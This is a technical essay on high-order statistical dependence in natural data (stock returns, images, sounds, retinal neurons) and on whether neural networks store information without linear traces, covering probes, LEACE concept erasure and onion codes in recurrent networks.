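Returns on different days are nearly uncorrelated, but different companies' returns on the same day are correlated, so the choice of blocks matters. Yang and Pan applied their canonical-correlation test to companies on the New York Stock Exchange between 2000 and 2002. They repeatedly drew 10 companies from one sector and 15 from another and compared their returns over 20 days. Using unsquared returns, the test rejected independence in 90 of 100 draws for finance and healthcare, and in 56 of 100 for basic industry and capital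 goods.

Analysts routinely correct returns for volatility by dividing them by an estimate of it. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues divided each return by the stock's standard deviation on that day and by its typical volatility at that time of day. They measured extreme values by *excess kurtosis*, the average fourth power of a standardized variable minus 3, which is zero for a bell curve. Before the correction, the excess kurtosis of one-minute returns ranged from about 10 to more than 1,000. Afterwards, the average across stocks was below 1 for returns measured over 15 minutes or longer.

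This would be expected if returns were bell-curve variables multiplied by a changing scale. But part of the improvement is arithmetic, because a trading day contains only about 19 20-minute returns, and none of them can be much more than four times the standard deviation computed from those same 19. Even perfect bell-curve data would have an excess kurtosis of about −0.3 after this step.

### Contrast in photographs

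Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so raw pixels are strongly correlated. Filtering the image reveals the hidden dependence. A *filter* here is a weighted sum of the pixels in a small patch, with weights that add up to zero. Its output is zero for a uniform patch and strongly positive or negative for an edge aligned with the filter, depending on which side of the edge is brighter. *Wavelets* are sets of such filters that cover many positions, orientations and sizes.

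In Wainwright and Simoncelli's model, the scale that neighbouring filters share is local *contrast*, or how much brightness varies within a region. Clear sky produces small outputs at every position, while foliage produces large outputs of both signs.

In 2001, Odelia Schwartz and Eero Simoncelli described this dependence by letting the outputs of nearby filters predict the variance of a given filter's output Lᵢ:

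Var(Lᵢ | neighbours) = σ² + w₁L₁² + w₂L₂² + …

The weights w set how strongly each neighbour's magnitude affects the spread, and σ² is the variance that remains when all the neighbours are zero. This is Engle's ARCH formula with neighbouring filters in place of earlier days. A plot of one filter's output against another's is shaped like a bow tie, narrow in the middle and wide at both ends.

Dividing by the predicted variance removes most of the dependence:

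Rᵢ = Lᵢ² / (σ² + w₁L₁² + w₂L₂² + …)

This operation is *divisive normalisation*. Suppose σ² is 1 and the weights add up to 1. If a filter and all its neighbours have outputs of magnitude 8, the normalised response is 64/65, or 0.98. If contrast falls fourfold, so that all the magnitudes are 2, the response falls by less than a fifth, to 4/5, or 0.80.

Neuroscientists had already used divisive normalisation to explain why a neuron in the visual cortex responds less to a pattern when the surrounding area has high contrast. Schwartz and Simoncelli chose the normalisation weights to make responses to natural images as independent as possible, and the model reproduced much of the behaviour of real neurons. This suggests that the visual system is adapted to the shared contrast in natural scenes.

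Divisive normalisation makes the outputs more independent by removing contrast from them, which leaves the contrast only in the divisor. A linear method applied to the normalised outputs would therefore still miss contrast as a shared latent. Keeping the logarithm of the divisor as an extra variable means that ordinary covariance between distant patches can detect their shared contrast.

CCA gives the same result on filter outputs as on pixels if the filters together preserve all the information in the pixels, because filtering alone is a linear change of variables. In either case, CCA on two distant patches mostly finds shared brightness and gradual shading.

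Brightness carries some information about contrast in raw light measurements. Doubling the light on a surface doubles both its average brightness and the differences between its pixels, so brighter patches tend to have a larger absolute spread. Taking logarithms of brightness, a common preprocessing step, removes this effect because doubling the light then adds the same constant to every pixel. Valerio Mante and colleagues reported in 2005 that brightness and contrast are nearly independent in natural scenes when contrast is measured relative to brightness. Average brightness is therefore a poor substitute for contrast after taking logarithms.

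### Textures and materials

Two patches of bark or gravel have much more in common than their contrast. *Efficient processing of natural scenes in visual cortex* (Tesileanu, Piasini and Balasubramanian, 2022) defines a *texture* as a collection of images with the same statistics, rather than a particular arrangement of light and dark. One sufficiently large patch is usually enough to identify a texture, because averaging over positions within the patch gives nearly the same result as averaging over the whole collection. This property is called *ergodicity*.

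Ergodicity explains why two distant patches of a texture have similar statistics even though their pixels differ. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels with grains about four pixels wide contains about 256 grains. A ±1 quantity is unpredictable at a single position, but if the grains are roughly independent, its average over them has a typical error of about 0.06.

Tesileanu and colleagues review experiments on black-and-white textures whose statistics involve the pixels in a two-by-two square. Ten numbers describe such a texture. One is the average brightness, four describe pairs of pixels, four describe triples, and one describes all four pixels together. If two distant patches share only their texture, covariance between their pixels, a linear measure, can detect a difference in average brightness but not in the other nine numbers.

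People use several of these statistics. Hermundstad and colleagues asked viewers to locate a strip of texture against random pixels, or a random strip against texture. Viewers were most sensitive to the statistics that varied most between patches of natural images.

For realistic textures, Javier Portilla and Simoncelli proposed a richer set of statistics in 2000. They split an image into wavelet outputs at four sizes and four orientations and computed 710 numbers from the result. These fall into four groups:

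- the distribution of brightness, including its mean, variance and asymmetry;
- correlations between nearby values in blurred versions of the image, which capture regular spacing;
- correlations between the magnitudes of wavelet outputs at nearby positions, at different orientations and at neighbouring sizes, which capture structures such as edges and corners;
- comparisons of wave alignment between neighbouring sizes, which help distinguish lines from edges and capture the effects of shading.

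To test their set of 710 statistics, Portilla and Simoncelli adjusted random noise until its statistics matched those of a photograph. For many materials, the result looked like another sample of the same material, although its pixels did not line up with those of the original. The statistics therefore capture much of what people recognise as a material. Most of them involve products or magnitudes, so they don't affect the average value of any pixel.

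Many kinds of bark and gravel have similar average brightness, although some materials, such as coal and snow, do not. Brightness also depends on the lighting, which two patches in one photograph often share, so a correlation between the patches' average brightness may come from the lighting rather than the material.

Texture-recognition programs often set every patch to the same mean and contrast. This removes the effects of lighting, but also the only information about the material that covariance between pixels could detect. The programs then apply filters, square or rectify the outputs, and average them over the patch. These averages have different means for different materials, so a linear method works well on them.

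### Sound envelopes and voices

A sound recording is a list of air-pressure values that swing above and below zero. Microphones and recording equipment usually remove any constant component, so a recording has no equivalent of an image's average brightness. A linear comparison of the average pressure in two recordings therefore reveals almost nothing about their source.

Filters can split a recording into frequency bands. The output of each band is a fast oscillation whose strength changes slowly, and this slowly changing strength is the *amplitude envelope*. Suppose two bands have the same envelope e(t):

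e(t) cos(2π·500t + φ₁) and e(t) cos(2π·1500t + φ₂)

The first oscillates 500 times per second and the second 1,500 times. Their product averages to zero over a few hundredths of a second because the oscillations move in and out of phase. The square of each, averaged over the same time, is ½e(t)², so the energies of the two bands rise and fall together. In speech, the onset of a syllable raises the energy in many bands at once. Schwartz and Simoncelli found the same bow-tie dependence in natural sounds as in photographs, and divisive normalisation fitted to sounds reproduced the responses of auditory nerve fibres.

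In 1995, Robert Shannon and colleagues split speech into a few frequency bands, kept only the envelope of each, and used it to control the loudness of random noise in that band. The noise was equally likely to be positive or negative at every instant, so the new recording had zero covariance with the original. Yet listeners could recognise most of the speech with only three or four bands.

People can also identify sounds such as rain and applause, which have no fixed sequence, from their envelopes. Josh McDermott and Simoncelli applied the texture approach to these sounds in 2011. They measured the envelopes' distributions, the correlations between envelopes and how fast they fluctuate, then adjusted random noise to match. Listeners could identify many of the synthetic sounds, even though the waveforms were new.

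Two distant stretches of speech can share a latent variable, the speaker's identity. The shape of the throat and mouth strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, which changes the power in each band but leaves the average pressure at zero. If speech were steady noise, one second of a band 100 hertz wide would contain about 200 independent values, enough to estimate its power to within about 10%. A twofold difference in power between two speakers would then be about seven times the typical error. Real speech requires a longer sample because the power in each band also changes with every vowel and consonant.

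Speech engineers rarely apply linear methods to raw waveforms. For decades, they have usually started by computing the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band over windows of a few hundredths of a second. Differences between voices then become differences in the means of these features, and linear methods can recover much of the speaker's identity.

Taking logarithms also turns a microphone's effect into a constant added to each band, since a microphone multiplies the power at each frequency by a roughly fixed factor. Engineers often remove that constant by subtracting each band's average over the recording. This also removes the speaker's average spectrum, so a linear method applied afterwards can't recover part of the latent that the logarithms had made visible.

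## Whether natural data contains high-degree dependence

Squares and products of two variables are enough to detect the shared latents in markets and voices, and much of what two patches of a texture share. Dependence that appears only in products of more than two variables is harder to establish. Such dependence is unlikely between distant parts of a noisy system that doesn't repair errors, but it could still link neighbouring pixels or nearby cells, and researchers have looked for it in both.

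### Parity in two-by-two windows

In *Variance predicts salience in central sensory processing*, Hermundstad, Briguglio and colleagues (2014) measured parity directly in 724 photographs of savannah in Botswana. They cut the photographs into patches, applied a filter that removed the average correlation between pixels, and then made the brighter half of each patch's pixels white and the darker half black. With white as +1 and black as −1, the parity of a two-by-two window is the product of its four pixels, as with the four coins.

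For each patch, they averaged this product over all the windows, and did the same for pairs and triples of pixels. They compared how much each average varied from patch to patch. The averages for horizontal and vertical neighbours varied most, followed by those for diagonal neighbours, the four-pixel product and the triples. In white noise, all the averages varied by about the same, much smaller amount.

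This variation is a form of shared information. If two distant windows in a patch are independent given its texture, then by the conditional-mean lemma the covariance of their parities equals the variance, across textures, of the average parity. Photographs therefore contain correlations between products of four pixels. But products of two pixels link the same windows more strongly, so checking only pairs would still reveal the connection.

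The low rank of the triples probably comes from sign symmetry, since triple products average to zero in any texture that has the same statistics as its negative.

The four-pixel product may also have a simple cause. When Hermundstad and colleagues blurred sharp photographs, the pair and four-pixel averages all rose. Simulated camera motion had the largest effect on the four-pixel average and on pairs aligned with the motion. Vertical motion smears an image into vertical streaks, so the two pixels in each column of a window usually match. If they always match, the product of all four is +1, whatever the relation between the columns. If they match 90% of the time, independently in each column, the average is 0.8 for vertical pairs and 0.64 for all four pixels.

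Hermundstad and colleagues removed blurred patches before ranking the statistics, but smoothness can affect sharp patches too. The average product of the four pixels varied two to six times as widely above zero as below it. Flat areas and edges along the rows or columns give a product of +1, while −1 requires one pixel to differ from the other three, as at a corner. The average therefore probably measures smoothness more than any hidden parity rule.

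Human sensitivity followed the same order, with pairs the easiest to detect, then the four-pixel product, then triples.

*Efficient coding of natural scene statistics predicts discrimination thresholds for grayscale textures* (Tesileanu, Conte and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with three grey levels. Describing a texture then takes 66 numbers, of which 48 involve three or four pixels. In photographs, those 48 varied much less than the numbers for pairs. Viewers were so insensitive to most of the 48 that the researchers couldn't measure reliable thresholds.

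The two findings can both be true. With three grey levels, the statistics depend on remainders after division by three, so none of them is the same quantity as the product of four signs. But the weak results for grey levels suggest that the four-pixel product is prominent partly because the images were reduced to black and white.

Edges provide stronger evidence of dependence among three variables. In *Third-Order Edge Statistics*, Lawlor and Zucker (2013) marked the position and angle of edges in photographs, then tested all 151 million triples of edges in a small patch against a model that allows only pairwise interactions. The test rejected this model for more than 99.99% of the triples. One reason is that two edges on a curve show how sharply it bends, which helps to predict the third. However, a significance test can detect an interaction without showing that it is large, and pairs of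 edges are also clearly related.

### Connected information

To measure how much of the dependence is high-order, we need a way to divide the total by order. Schneidman, Still and colleagues proposed one in *Network information and connected correlations* (2003). They start from the *multi-information*, the sum of the variables' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. For the four coins in the two rooms, this is 4 − 3 = 1 bit.

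Suppose an observer can see only k variables at a time but learns the exact frequencies for every group of k. Many joint distributions may fit those frequencies. The observer chooses the one with the highest entropy, Sₖ, which adds no structure beyond what the frequencies require. The *connected information* of order k is the drop in entropy when the size of the groups rises from k−1 to k:

I_C(k) = Sₖ₋₁ − Sₖ

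These terms are never negative, and those of order two and above add up to the multi-information. In the two rooms, any three coins look independent and fair, so S₁, S₂ and S₃ are all 4 bits, while S₄ is 3 bits, which means the entire bit of multi-information is of order four.

For variables with values ±1, the highest-entropy distribution that fits all the pairs is

P(x) ∝ exp(Σ hᵢxᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ)

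This is a *pairwise maximum-entropy model*. Each hᵢ pushes one variable towards +1 or −1, and each Jᵢⱼ pushes two variables to agree or disagree.

A pairwise model can still produce correlations among three variables. Suppose a lamp lights only when two fair coins both show heads. If we score heads and "lit" as 1 and other outcomes as 0, subtract each variable's mean and multiply the three results, the average product is 1/16 rather than zero. Yet the pair frequencies determine the whole distribution, because we can tell from them that the lamp never lights when either coin shows tails and that it lights exactly as often as both coins show heads. Schneidman and colleagues calculate that all 0.81 bits of multi-information in this example are of order two.

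In a pairwise model, as in a Gaussian, two blocks of variables with zero covariance between them are independent. When the cross-covariance is zero, the product of the blocks' marginal distributions has the same means and covariances as the original distribution, and at least as much entropy. A pairwise model is the only distribution with the highest entropy for its means and covariances, so it must equal the product.

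The argument also limits shared information when a pairwise model fits the data only approximately. If two blocks of ±1 variables have zero cross-covariance, the information they share can't exceed the total connected information of order three and above.

### Recordings from the retina

Neurons are a natural test because each one either fires or stays silent in a short time window. In *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, Schneidman, Berry and colleagues recorded 40 cells in a salamander retina shown natural scenes. In 20-millisecond windows, 90% of pairs had correlations between −0.02 and 0.1. Yet ten cells spiked simultaneously several times a minute, which would happen about once every three weeks if the cells were independent.

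A pairwise model captured about 90% of the multi-information in groups of ten cells. Results were similar for guinea pig retinas and cultured cortical neurons. The limit above implies that two blocks with zero cross-covariance within such a group could share at most about a tenth of the group's multi-information.

This is weaker evidence against parity codes than it seems, because covariance would detect a parity code among cells that rarely fire. Suppose the latent is whether an odd or even number of cells in a block fire. When the number is odd, at least one cell must fire. So if the latent doesn't change any cell's average rate, the block must average at least one spike per window. These cells fired between 0.3 and 4.5 times a second, so ten of them average at most 0.9 spikes per window. Any parity they shared would therefore change their average rates and produce ordinary correlations.

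Barreiro, Gjorgjieva and colleagues (2014), in *When do microcircuits produce beyond-pairwise correlations?*, asked which circuits pairwise models fail to describe. For three cells, the worst possible case is XOR, where the pairwise model misses one bit. In simulations of cells that sum shared and private inputs and fire above a threshold, the most they found it to miss was 0.091 bits. This happened when the shared input clustered around two levels, much like a binary latent variable. The retina's filtering smooths out light that switches between two levels, which removes one source of high-order dependence.

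Pairwise models are less accurate for larger groups of cells. Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2014), in *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons*, modelled up to 120 retinal cells. From about 40 cells, the pairwise model gave inaccurate predictions of how often many cells fire together. At 100 cells, its predicted probability that every cell is silent was wrong by a factor of nearly three. Its predicted correlations among triples of cells were in the right order, but it overestimated the positive ones and failed to predict strongly negative ones.

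Tkačik and colleagues removed most of this mismatch by also requiring the model to match how often each possible number of cells fires at once. For 100 cells, this adds about 100 parameters to the existing 5,050, and it roughly halved the error for triples. They suggest that an inhibitory neuron connected to most of the others could have this effect. The missing dependence therefore looks more like a shared influence on overall activity than like a parity. Only about 6% of pairs had a correlation indistinguishable from zero, so a linear method would find a link between almost any two sizeable groups of these cells.

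*Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) compares groups of 100 neurons with nearly the same average activity and pairwise correlations, and concludes that these statistics alone don't guarantee that a pairwise model will fit well. Much larger populations are also hard to model because of the number of parameters, which is about 500,000 for a pairwise model of 1,000 cells. *Neural subspaces, minimax entropy, and mean-field theory for networks of neurons* (2025) identifies population size and recording time as the main constraints.

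In *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, Pérez-Reche (2026) reviews a theorem that suggests why shared influences rarely create parities. It uses *O-information*, which is positive when variables mostly repeat one another and negative when they are mostly informative in combination. Three copies of a fair bit have an O-information of +1 bit, and two fair bits with their XOR have −1 bit. Variables that respond in a fixed way to a shared Gaussian influence and don't interact directly can only produce repetition. Negative values require a response that changes over time, or direct interactions as well as the shared influence.

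### Classifiers trained on matched images

Another way to look for high-degree dependence is to remove it from a data set and see what a classifier can still learn. Here the class label is the second block. A difference between the average images of two classes has degree one in the pixels, and a difference between their covariance matrices has degree two.

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) replaced each of the ten classes of small photographs in CIFAR-10 with random images from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance. A network trained on these imitations classified real photographs as well as one trained on the originals, but only for the first 50 or so training steps. With two more realistic sets of imitations, made with generative models, the match in accuracy lasted about 1,000 and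 2,000 steps. Means and covariances therefore account for only the beginning of learning.

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the experiment, training networks on real photographs and testing them on altered ones. When they changed images of one class to have the mean and covariance of another, one type of network assigned more than 40% of them to the new class after about 1,000 training steps, compared with 10% by chance. Later, the networks relied less on these statistics. The importance of higher degrees varied between data sets. Random images with the means and covariances of handwritten digits were recognisable as digits, but those based on CIFAR-10 looked nothing like their classes.

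Belrose and colleagues, who also tested language models, proved that if each token (a word or part of a word) has its own 0-or-1 variable at each position, the frequencies of combinations of k tokens are moments of degree k. Early in training, the models became better at predicting random text that matched only the frequencies of single tokens or adjacent pairs, then became worse at it as they learned other patterns. The later decline doesn't prove that the models had learned statistics above degree two, because the random text left out correlations between tokens further apart, which are also of degree two.

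In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) separated the degrees more cleanly by splitting each image into waves. As in multi-reference alignment, the strengths of the waves (amplitudes) determine the covariances between pixels, while their positions (phases) affect only higher degrees. They trained networks to distinguish photographs of cotton from photographs of lace, then swapped the phases between classes in the test images. Early in training the swap made no difference, but later it reduced performance, which shows that the networks had begun to use phase.

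The networks also learned to tell lace from cotton by phase alone, when Ricci and colleagues gave the lace images the amplitudes of cotton images. This is good evidence that natural textures contain dependence above degree two. The networks learned much more slowly when every wave in both classes had the same amplitude, even though the phases were unchanged.

Ricci and colleagues' theory helps explain the difference. They altered the phase of one wave in Gaussian noise so that the change first appears in products of four pixels. If all waves have equal average strength, a single neuron trained once on each observation needs about N³ observations to find the change, where N is the number of pixels. For a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, that is about 17 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. In photographs, broad waves are much stronger than fine ones. Ricci and colleagues conjecture that the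 neuron needs only about N observations if the altered wave is among the strong ones, and learning was also much faster in their simulations.

Photographs therefore contain useful high-degree dependence, but the examples of it that networks learn quickly come with strong low-degree structure. These experiments can't rule out high-degree dependence that lacks such structure and that gradient descent would fail to find.

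### Parities in computers and genes

The clearest examples of high-degree dependence are in engineered data. Each bit of a standard 32-bit checksum is the parity of about half the bits in the message, possibly with a fixed inversion. In a 1,500-byte network packet, that is about 6,000 bits. The error-correcting codes in Wi-Fi and 5G use many overlapping parities, each covering between a few and a few dozen bits. In secret sharing, the shares depend on one another only in sufficiently large groups.

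Compressed and encrypted files hide dependence in more complicated ways. Compression removes predictable patterns and makes the meaning of each bit depend on the bits before it, so two similar documents can have little bitwise correlation once compressed. Decompressing them reveals the similarity. If someone encrypts a file twice with independent 256-bit keys, the two encrypted files share all but at most 512 bits of the original's information. With a good cipher, nobody knows a practical way to detect this without the keys.

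Living cells protect their DNA by copying rather than by parity. Each letter on one strand determines the letter opposite it, so ordinary correlation reveals the link if each possible letter is coded as its own variable.

One natural case is *epistasis*, in which the effect of one gene variant depends on another, though geneticists disagree about how much it contributes to common traits. In its purest form, a trait appears when an organism has exactly one of two variants, and neither variant alone has any average effect.

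A linear method completely misses an exact XOR rule only if the variants are balanced. Suppose an organism has one copy of each gene and shows a trait when it carries exactly one of two variants. If the variants are independent and each occurs in 10% of the population, a carrier of one usually lacks the other and so has the trait. A weighted sum of the two variants then explains 78% of the variation in the trait, compared with none if each variant occurs in half the population. Natural variables are seldom so evenly balanced, so parities that linear methods miss completely are less likely outside engineered systems.

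### What a failed search shows

Researchers can test a small group of variables for dependence of any order by measuring how often each combination of values occurs. Ten cells have only 1,024 patterns of firing and silence, so a long recording can provide enough data. Tkačik and colleagues note that this becomes impractical beyond about 20 cells.

A complete search of small groups can miss a parity rule spread across a larger population. Schneidman and colleagues analysed 250 groups of ten from their 40 retinal cells. If five particular cells obeyed a parity rule, 250 random groups would have only about a 9% chance of including all five in the same group.

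Even small image patches have far too many long products of pixels to check, and the bounds on statistical query algorithms show that choosing averages cleverly doesn't get around this. Limited data are a separate obstacle, because the number of observations needed grows exponentially with the order of the dependence, as Pérez-Reche notes. Researchers also can't work out how much dependence remains by subtracting what they have found from a known total, because nobody knows the true entropy of natural photographs.

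The fact that no one has found parities in nature is therefore weak evidence that none exist. The arguments from noise and imbalance are better reasons to expect parities to be rare, but they depend on assumptions about the system.

A failed search for high-degree dependence would be more informative if the same method could find a dependence planted in the data. For example, a researcher could choose five pixels in each of two image patches and compute, for each patch, the parity of the last binary digits of their brightness values. Whenever the two parities differ, the researcher would flip one digit to make them agree, a change too small to see. Doing this to only some of the images would make the planted signal weaker.

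Someone who doesn't know the chosen pixels then searches for the link. If the method finds planted parities of three bits but not five, its failure to find natural ones is evidence only against parities of up to three bits. Shuffling which patches belong together tests for the opposite error, because any link the method still reports is a false alarm.

Data from a known process allow a more detailed test. Bardone and Goldt planted signals in the mean, the covariance and the higher moments of artificial data, then tested a network on versions with some of the signals removed. The network learned the signals in that order, with long plateaus in between. Someone who stopped training during a plateau could easily have concluded that there were no more signals to learn.

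Interventions can avoid the search. In a simulation, a researcher can change one variable, rerun the system with the same random numbers and see whether a distant quantity changes. This reveals the members of a parity one at a time. This method is impossible to use with a collection of photographs but straightforward in an artificial neural network, where researchers can record and alter every activation.

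## Whether neural networks store information without linear traces

An artificial neural network turns its input into a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and recomputes the list at each layer. Researchers find out what the activations contain by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input, such as whether a word is plural, from the activations at one layer. Training the probe does not change the network.

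A *linear probe* predicts from weighted sums of the activations. A nonlinear probe is usually a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a small neural network. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trains both kinds on each layer of a language model and compares them to tell whether the model encodes a word's base form and grammatical features linearly or nonlinearly. If an MLP probe can recover a latent and a linear probe can't, the activations contain the latent without a linear trace. The activations are then one block and the label is the other, like the lamp in the earlier example.

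Comparing linear and MLP probes can overstate or understate how much information a network stores nonlinearly. If a layer stores two coin flips separately, an MLP probe can learn to compute their parity even if the network never does. And an MLP probe trained by gradient descent would probably miss a parity of ten activations, because finding it takes too much computation.

### When linear probes fail

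A linear probe fails exactly when its label has zero covariance with every activation, as *LEACE* (2023) proved. Let Zⱼ be 1 for inputs in class j and 0 for all others. Then

Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Z=j) (E[Xᵢ|Z=j] − E[Xᵢ])

If every covariance is zero, every class has the same mean activations. This is the condition from the conditional-mean lemma, with the label as the latent.

The rest of the proof relies on the usual training scores, squared error and cross-entropy, being *convex*, which means that replacing a probe's varying predictions for a class with their average never makes the score worse. For a linear probe, that average is its prediction at the class mean. If all the class means coincide, the average is the same for every class, so the probe can't beat the best constant guess. Conversely, if no linear probe beats a constant guess under cross-entropy, the class means are equal.

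The result doesn't cover raw accuracy, which isn't convex. Suppose an activation is 1 for 90% of inputs in one class and −9 for the rest, and −1 for 90% of inputs in the other class and 9 for the rest. Both classes have a mean of zero, but a threshold at zero classifies 90% of inputs correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks one class above another. In this example, a random input from the first class has a higher activation than one from the second 81% of the time.

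The LEACE paper also introduces a method of the same name (short for least-squares concept erasure), which makes the covariances zero while changing the activations as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

W rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have variance one, P keeps only the directions that covary with the label, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For example, let the first activation be Z + n and the second be n, where Z is a ±1 label and n is independent noise with mean zero and variance one. Deleting the first activation would remove the label but also some of the noise. LEACE uses the second activation to separate the label from the noise in the first, so it subtracts only Z and returns (n, n).

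Erasing a label with k classes removes at most k−1 dimensions from the activations. The paper tested LEACE on short biographies processed by BERT, an early language model. After LEACE removed gender from the activations, logistic regression predicted gender no better than guessing, while the accuracy of predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### What survives linear erasure

Nonlinear probes still recover nearly everything. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, trained MLP probes on three data sets before and after applying LEACE:

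| Activations | Label | Accuracy before | Accuracy after LEACE | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, biographies | Gender | 99.4% | 98.6% | 53.5% |
| GloVe, single words | Gender association | 100% | 96.3% | 50% |
| DeepMoji, tweets | Dialect, as a proxy for race | 88.0% | 84.5% | 50% |

The labels did become harder to learn. For the biographies, description length, which measures the effort a probe needs, rose from 2.7 to 15.7 kilobits.

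Erasure can create a nonlinear code that wasn't there before, so finding one afterward doesn't show that BERT originally stored gender nonlinearly. Suppose a biography reveals gender, Z = ±1, through either a pronoun or a first name, with equal odds. One activation equals Z if the cue is a pronoun and 0 otherwise. A second equals Z if the cue is a name and 0 otherwise. A third, c, is 1 for a pronoun and −1 for a name. The first two always sum to Z, so before erasure a linear probe is always right.

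LEACE removes that sum, so the three activations become cZ/2, −cZ/2 and c. None of them has any covariance with Z, but the product of the first and third is always Z/2, so LEACE has turned a linear code into a two-bit parity code. The 98.6% therefore shows that the activations contain evidence of gender above degree one. It doesn't show that BERT stored gender in a form that linear probes miss, since linear probes could plainly detect it before erasure.

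Removing the nonlinear traces that LEACE leaves also removes other useful information. Saillenfest and Lemberger followed LEACE with a method that discards further dimensions. To lower the accuracy for gender to 55.9%, it kept only 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and the accuracy for profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) used a nonlinear encoder and kept the accuracy for profession at about 74% with a similar level of erasure. Some loss is unavoidable because profession is itself evidence of gender. The LEACE paper conjectures that no practical method can remove all nonlinear traces without other damage unless we know how the data arose, since activations could in principle encode a label like a cipher.

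A network may not use the information that survives linear erasure. The LEACE paper erased linear part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models. The prediction error of LLaMA 30B rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random dimensions left it at 0.62. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) used LEACE on models trained for translation and semantic parsing, and concluded that most of the syntactic information the models use is linear. These results are good evidence that networks rely heavily on linear codes, but they provide little evidence about other information that the same networks might hold nonlinearly.

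A later layer can also restore a linear trace. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), LEACE removed one numerical property from the output of a model's first block of layers, leaving covariances with that property no larger than 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Immediately after the next attention step, which moves information between positions in the input, a linear probe explained 90.9% of the property's variance, compared with 91.2% without erasure. This need not involve a nonlinear code, because the erasure was fitted to the average over all positions. Covariances at individual positions could have cancelled out in that average and so survived the erasure. Attention weights positions unequally, so it could have undone the cancellation.

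### Why most storage should be linear

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks encode concepts as directions, so that a weighted sum of activations measures how strongly a concept is present. Its strong form covers every concept.

The main argument that networks store information linearly comes from how they are built. Each layer starts by multiplying its input by a matrix, so each neuron receives a weighted sum. A neuron with suitable weights can pick up a latent stored along a direction, but it can pick up a parity of two coins only after other neurons have computed the product. Training also finds weighted sums sooner than products, as happened with the classifiers trained on matched images. Finally, a language model's last step scores every possible next word by a weighted sum of the final activations, so anything that influences the choice of word must by then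 lie along some direction.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size, may favour directions over magnitudes, but still calls the strong form of the hypothesis "almost certainly false" for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models.

### Parts of a network that multiply

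Transformers contain parts that read products directly. An attention step decides how much information to move between two positions by computing a score from their activations x and y:

score = xᵀMy

Here M is a learned matrix, and the score is a weighted sum of products, each with one factor from x and one from y. If one position stores the first coin of a pair and another stores the second, the score can be positive when the coins match and negative when they differ, so the model can use the parity even though it cannot be read from either position alone.

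Many language models also have *gated units*, which multiply two weighted sums, usually after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. Without that function, a single unit could multiply x₁ − x₂ by x₁ + x₂, which gives the latent in the two-direction code. A transformer therefore needs little computation to read codes of degree two, so the argument for linear storage depends more on which codes the network learns first than on which codes it can use.

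Magnitude can also carry information, but a magnitude code often has a linear trace. Suppose a latent multiplies every activation by a scale z. If the activations average zero, this is a variance code. Otherwise, changing z also shifts their mean, which a linear probe detects.

Normalisation can also create a linear trace. For example, 99 of 100 activations might have mean zero and a variance of either 1 or 4, depending on the latent, while the last is always 10. Dividing them all by their root mean square turns the 10 into about 7.1 when the variance is 1 and 4.5 when it is 4. No activation's mean depended on the latent before normalisation, but the mean of the last one now does, because its value varies with the divisor. It plays the same role as the extra variable that makes contrast visible in normalised images. Without such a reference, normalisation only removes the overall scale.

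LayerNorm, a common form of normalisation, subtracts the mean of the activations before rescaling them. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) proposes that in models with LayerNorm, magnitude encodes how deeply a word is nested in the grammar of its sentence, while direction mostly governs attention. The paper calls this a working hypothesis and says it may not apply to models with RMSNorm, which rescales without subtracting the mean. Even if the hypothesis is right, grammatical depth has no linear trace only if the average activation vector is the same at every depth.

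Networks can use information above degree two when lower-degree information is missing. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) trained image classifiers on data from which a quadratic version of LEACE had removed class differences in mean and covariance. Two modern architectures learned more slowly at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their error dropped sharply and ended up lower than with unedited images. However, equalising covariances requires a different edit for each class, and these edits may leave patterns that a network can learn, so the experiment is better evidence about what networks can use than about what images contain.

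### Onion codes in small recurrent networks

The clearest known exception to the strong hypothesis comes from a memory task. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. A *recurrent network* reads one symbol at a time and keeps only a fixed number of activations, called its state, so the state after the last symbol has to contain the whole sequence.

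A linear code would need 270 directions, one for each symbol in each position. The smallest networks had states of only 48 or 64 activations. They used one direction per symbol and marked position by scale, adding each later symbol at a smaller scale. Csordás and colleagues call this an *onion representation*, because a reader has to peel off the largest layer to see the next.

A version with one activation and three ±1 bits shows how it works. Let the state be

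h = b₁ + 0.4b₂ + 0.16b₃

If h is 0.76, its sign gives b₁ = 1, because the other two terms together never exceed 0.56. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.24, so b₂ = −1. Adding 0.4 leaves 0.16, so b₃ = 1. The networks can do this because they receive each symbol they produce as their next input and can then subtract that symbol's term from the state.

Csordás and colleagues then trained several probes to recover the sequence from the final state. The last probe in the table removes the layers one at a time.

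| Size of state | Linear probe | MLP probe | Onion probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1% | 4% | 97% |
| 128 | 31% | 55% | 100% |
| 256 | 89% | 98% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 99% | 100% | 100% |

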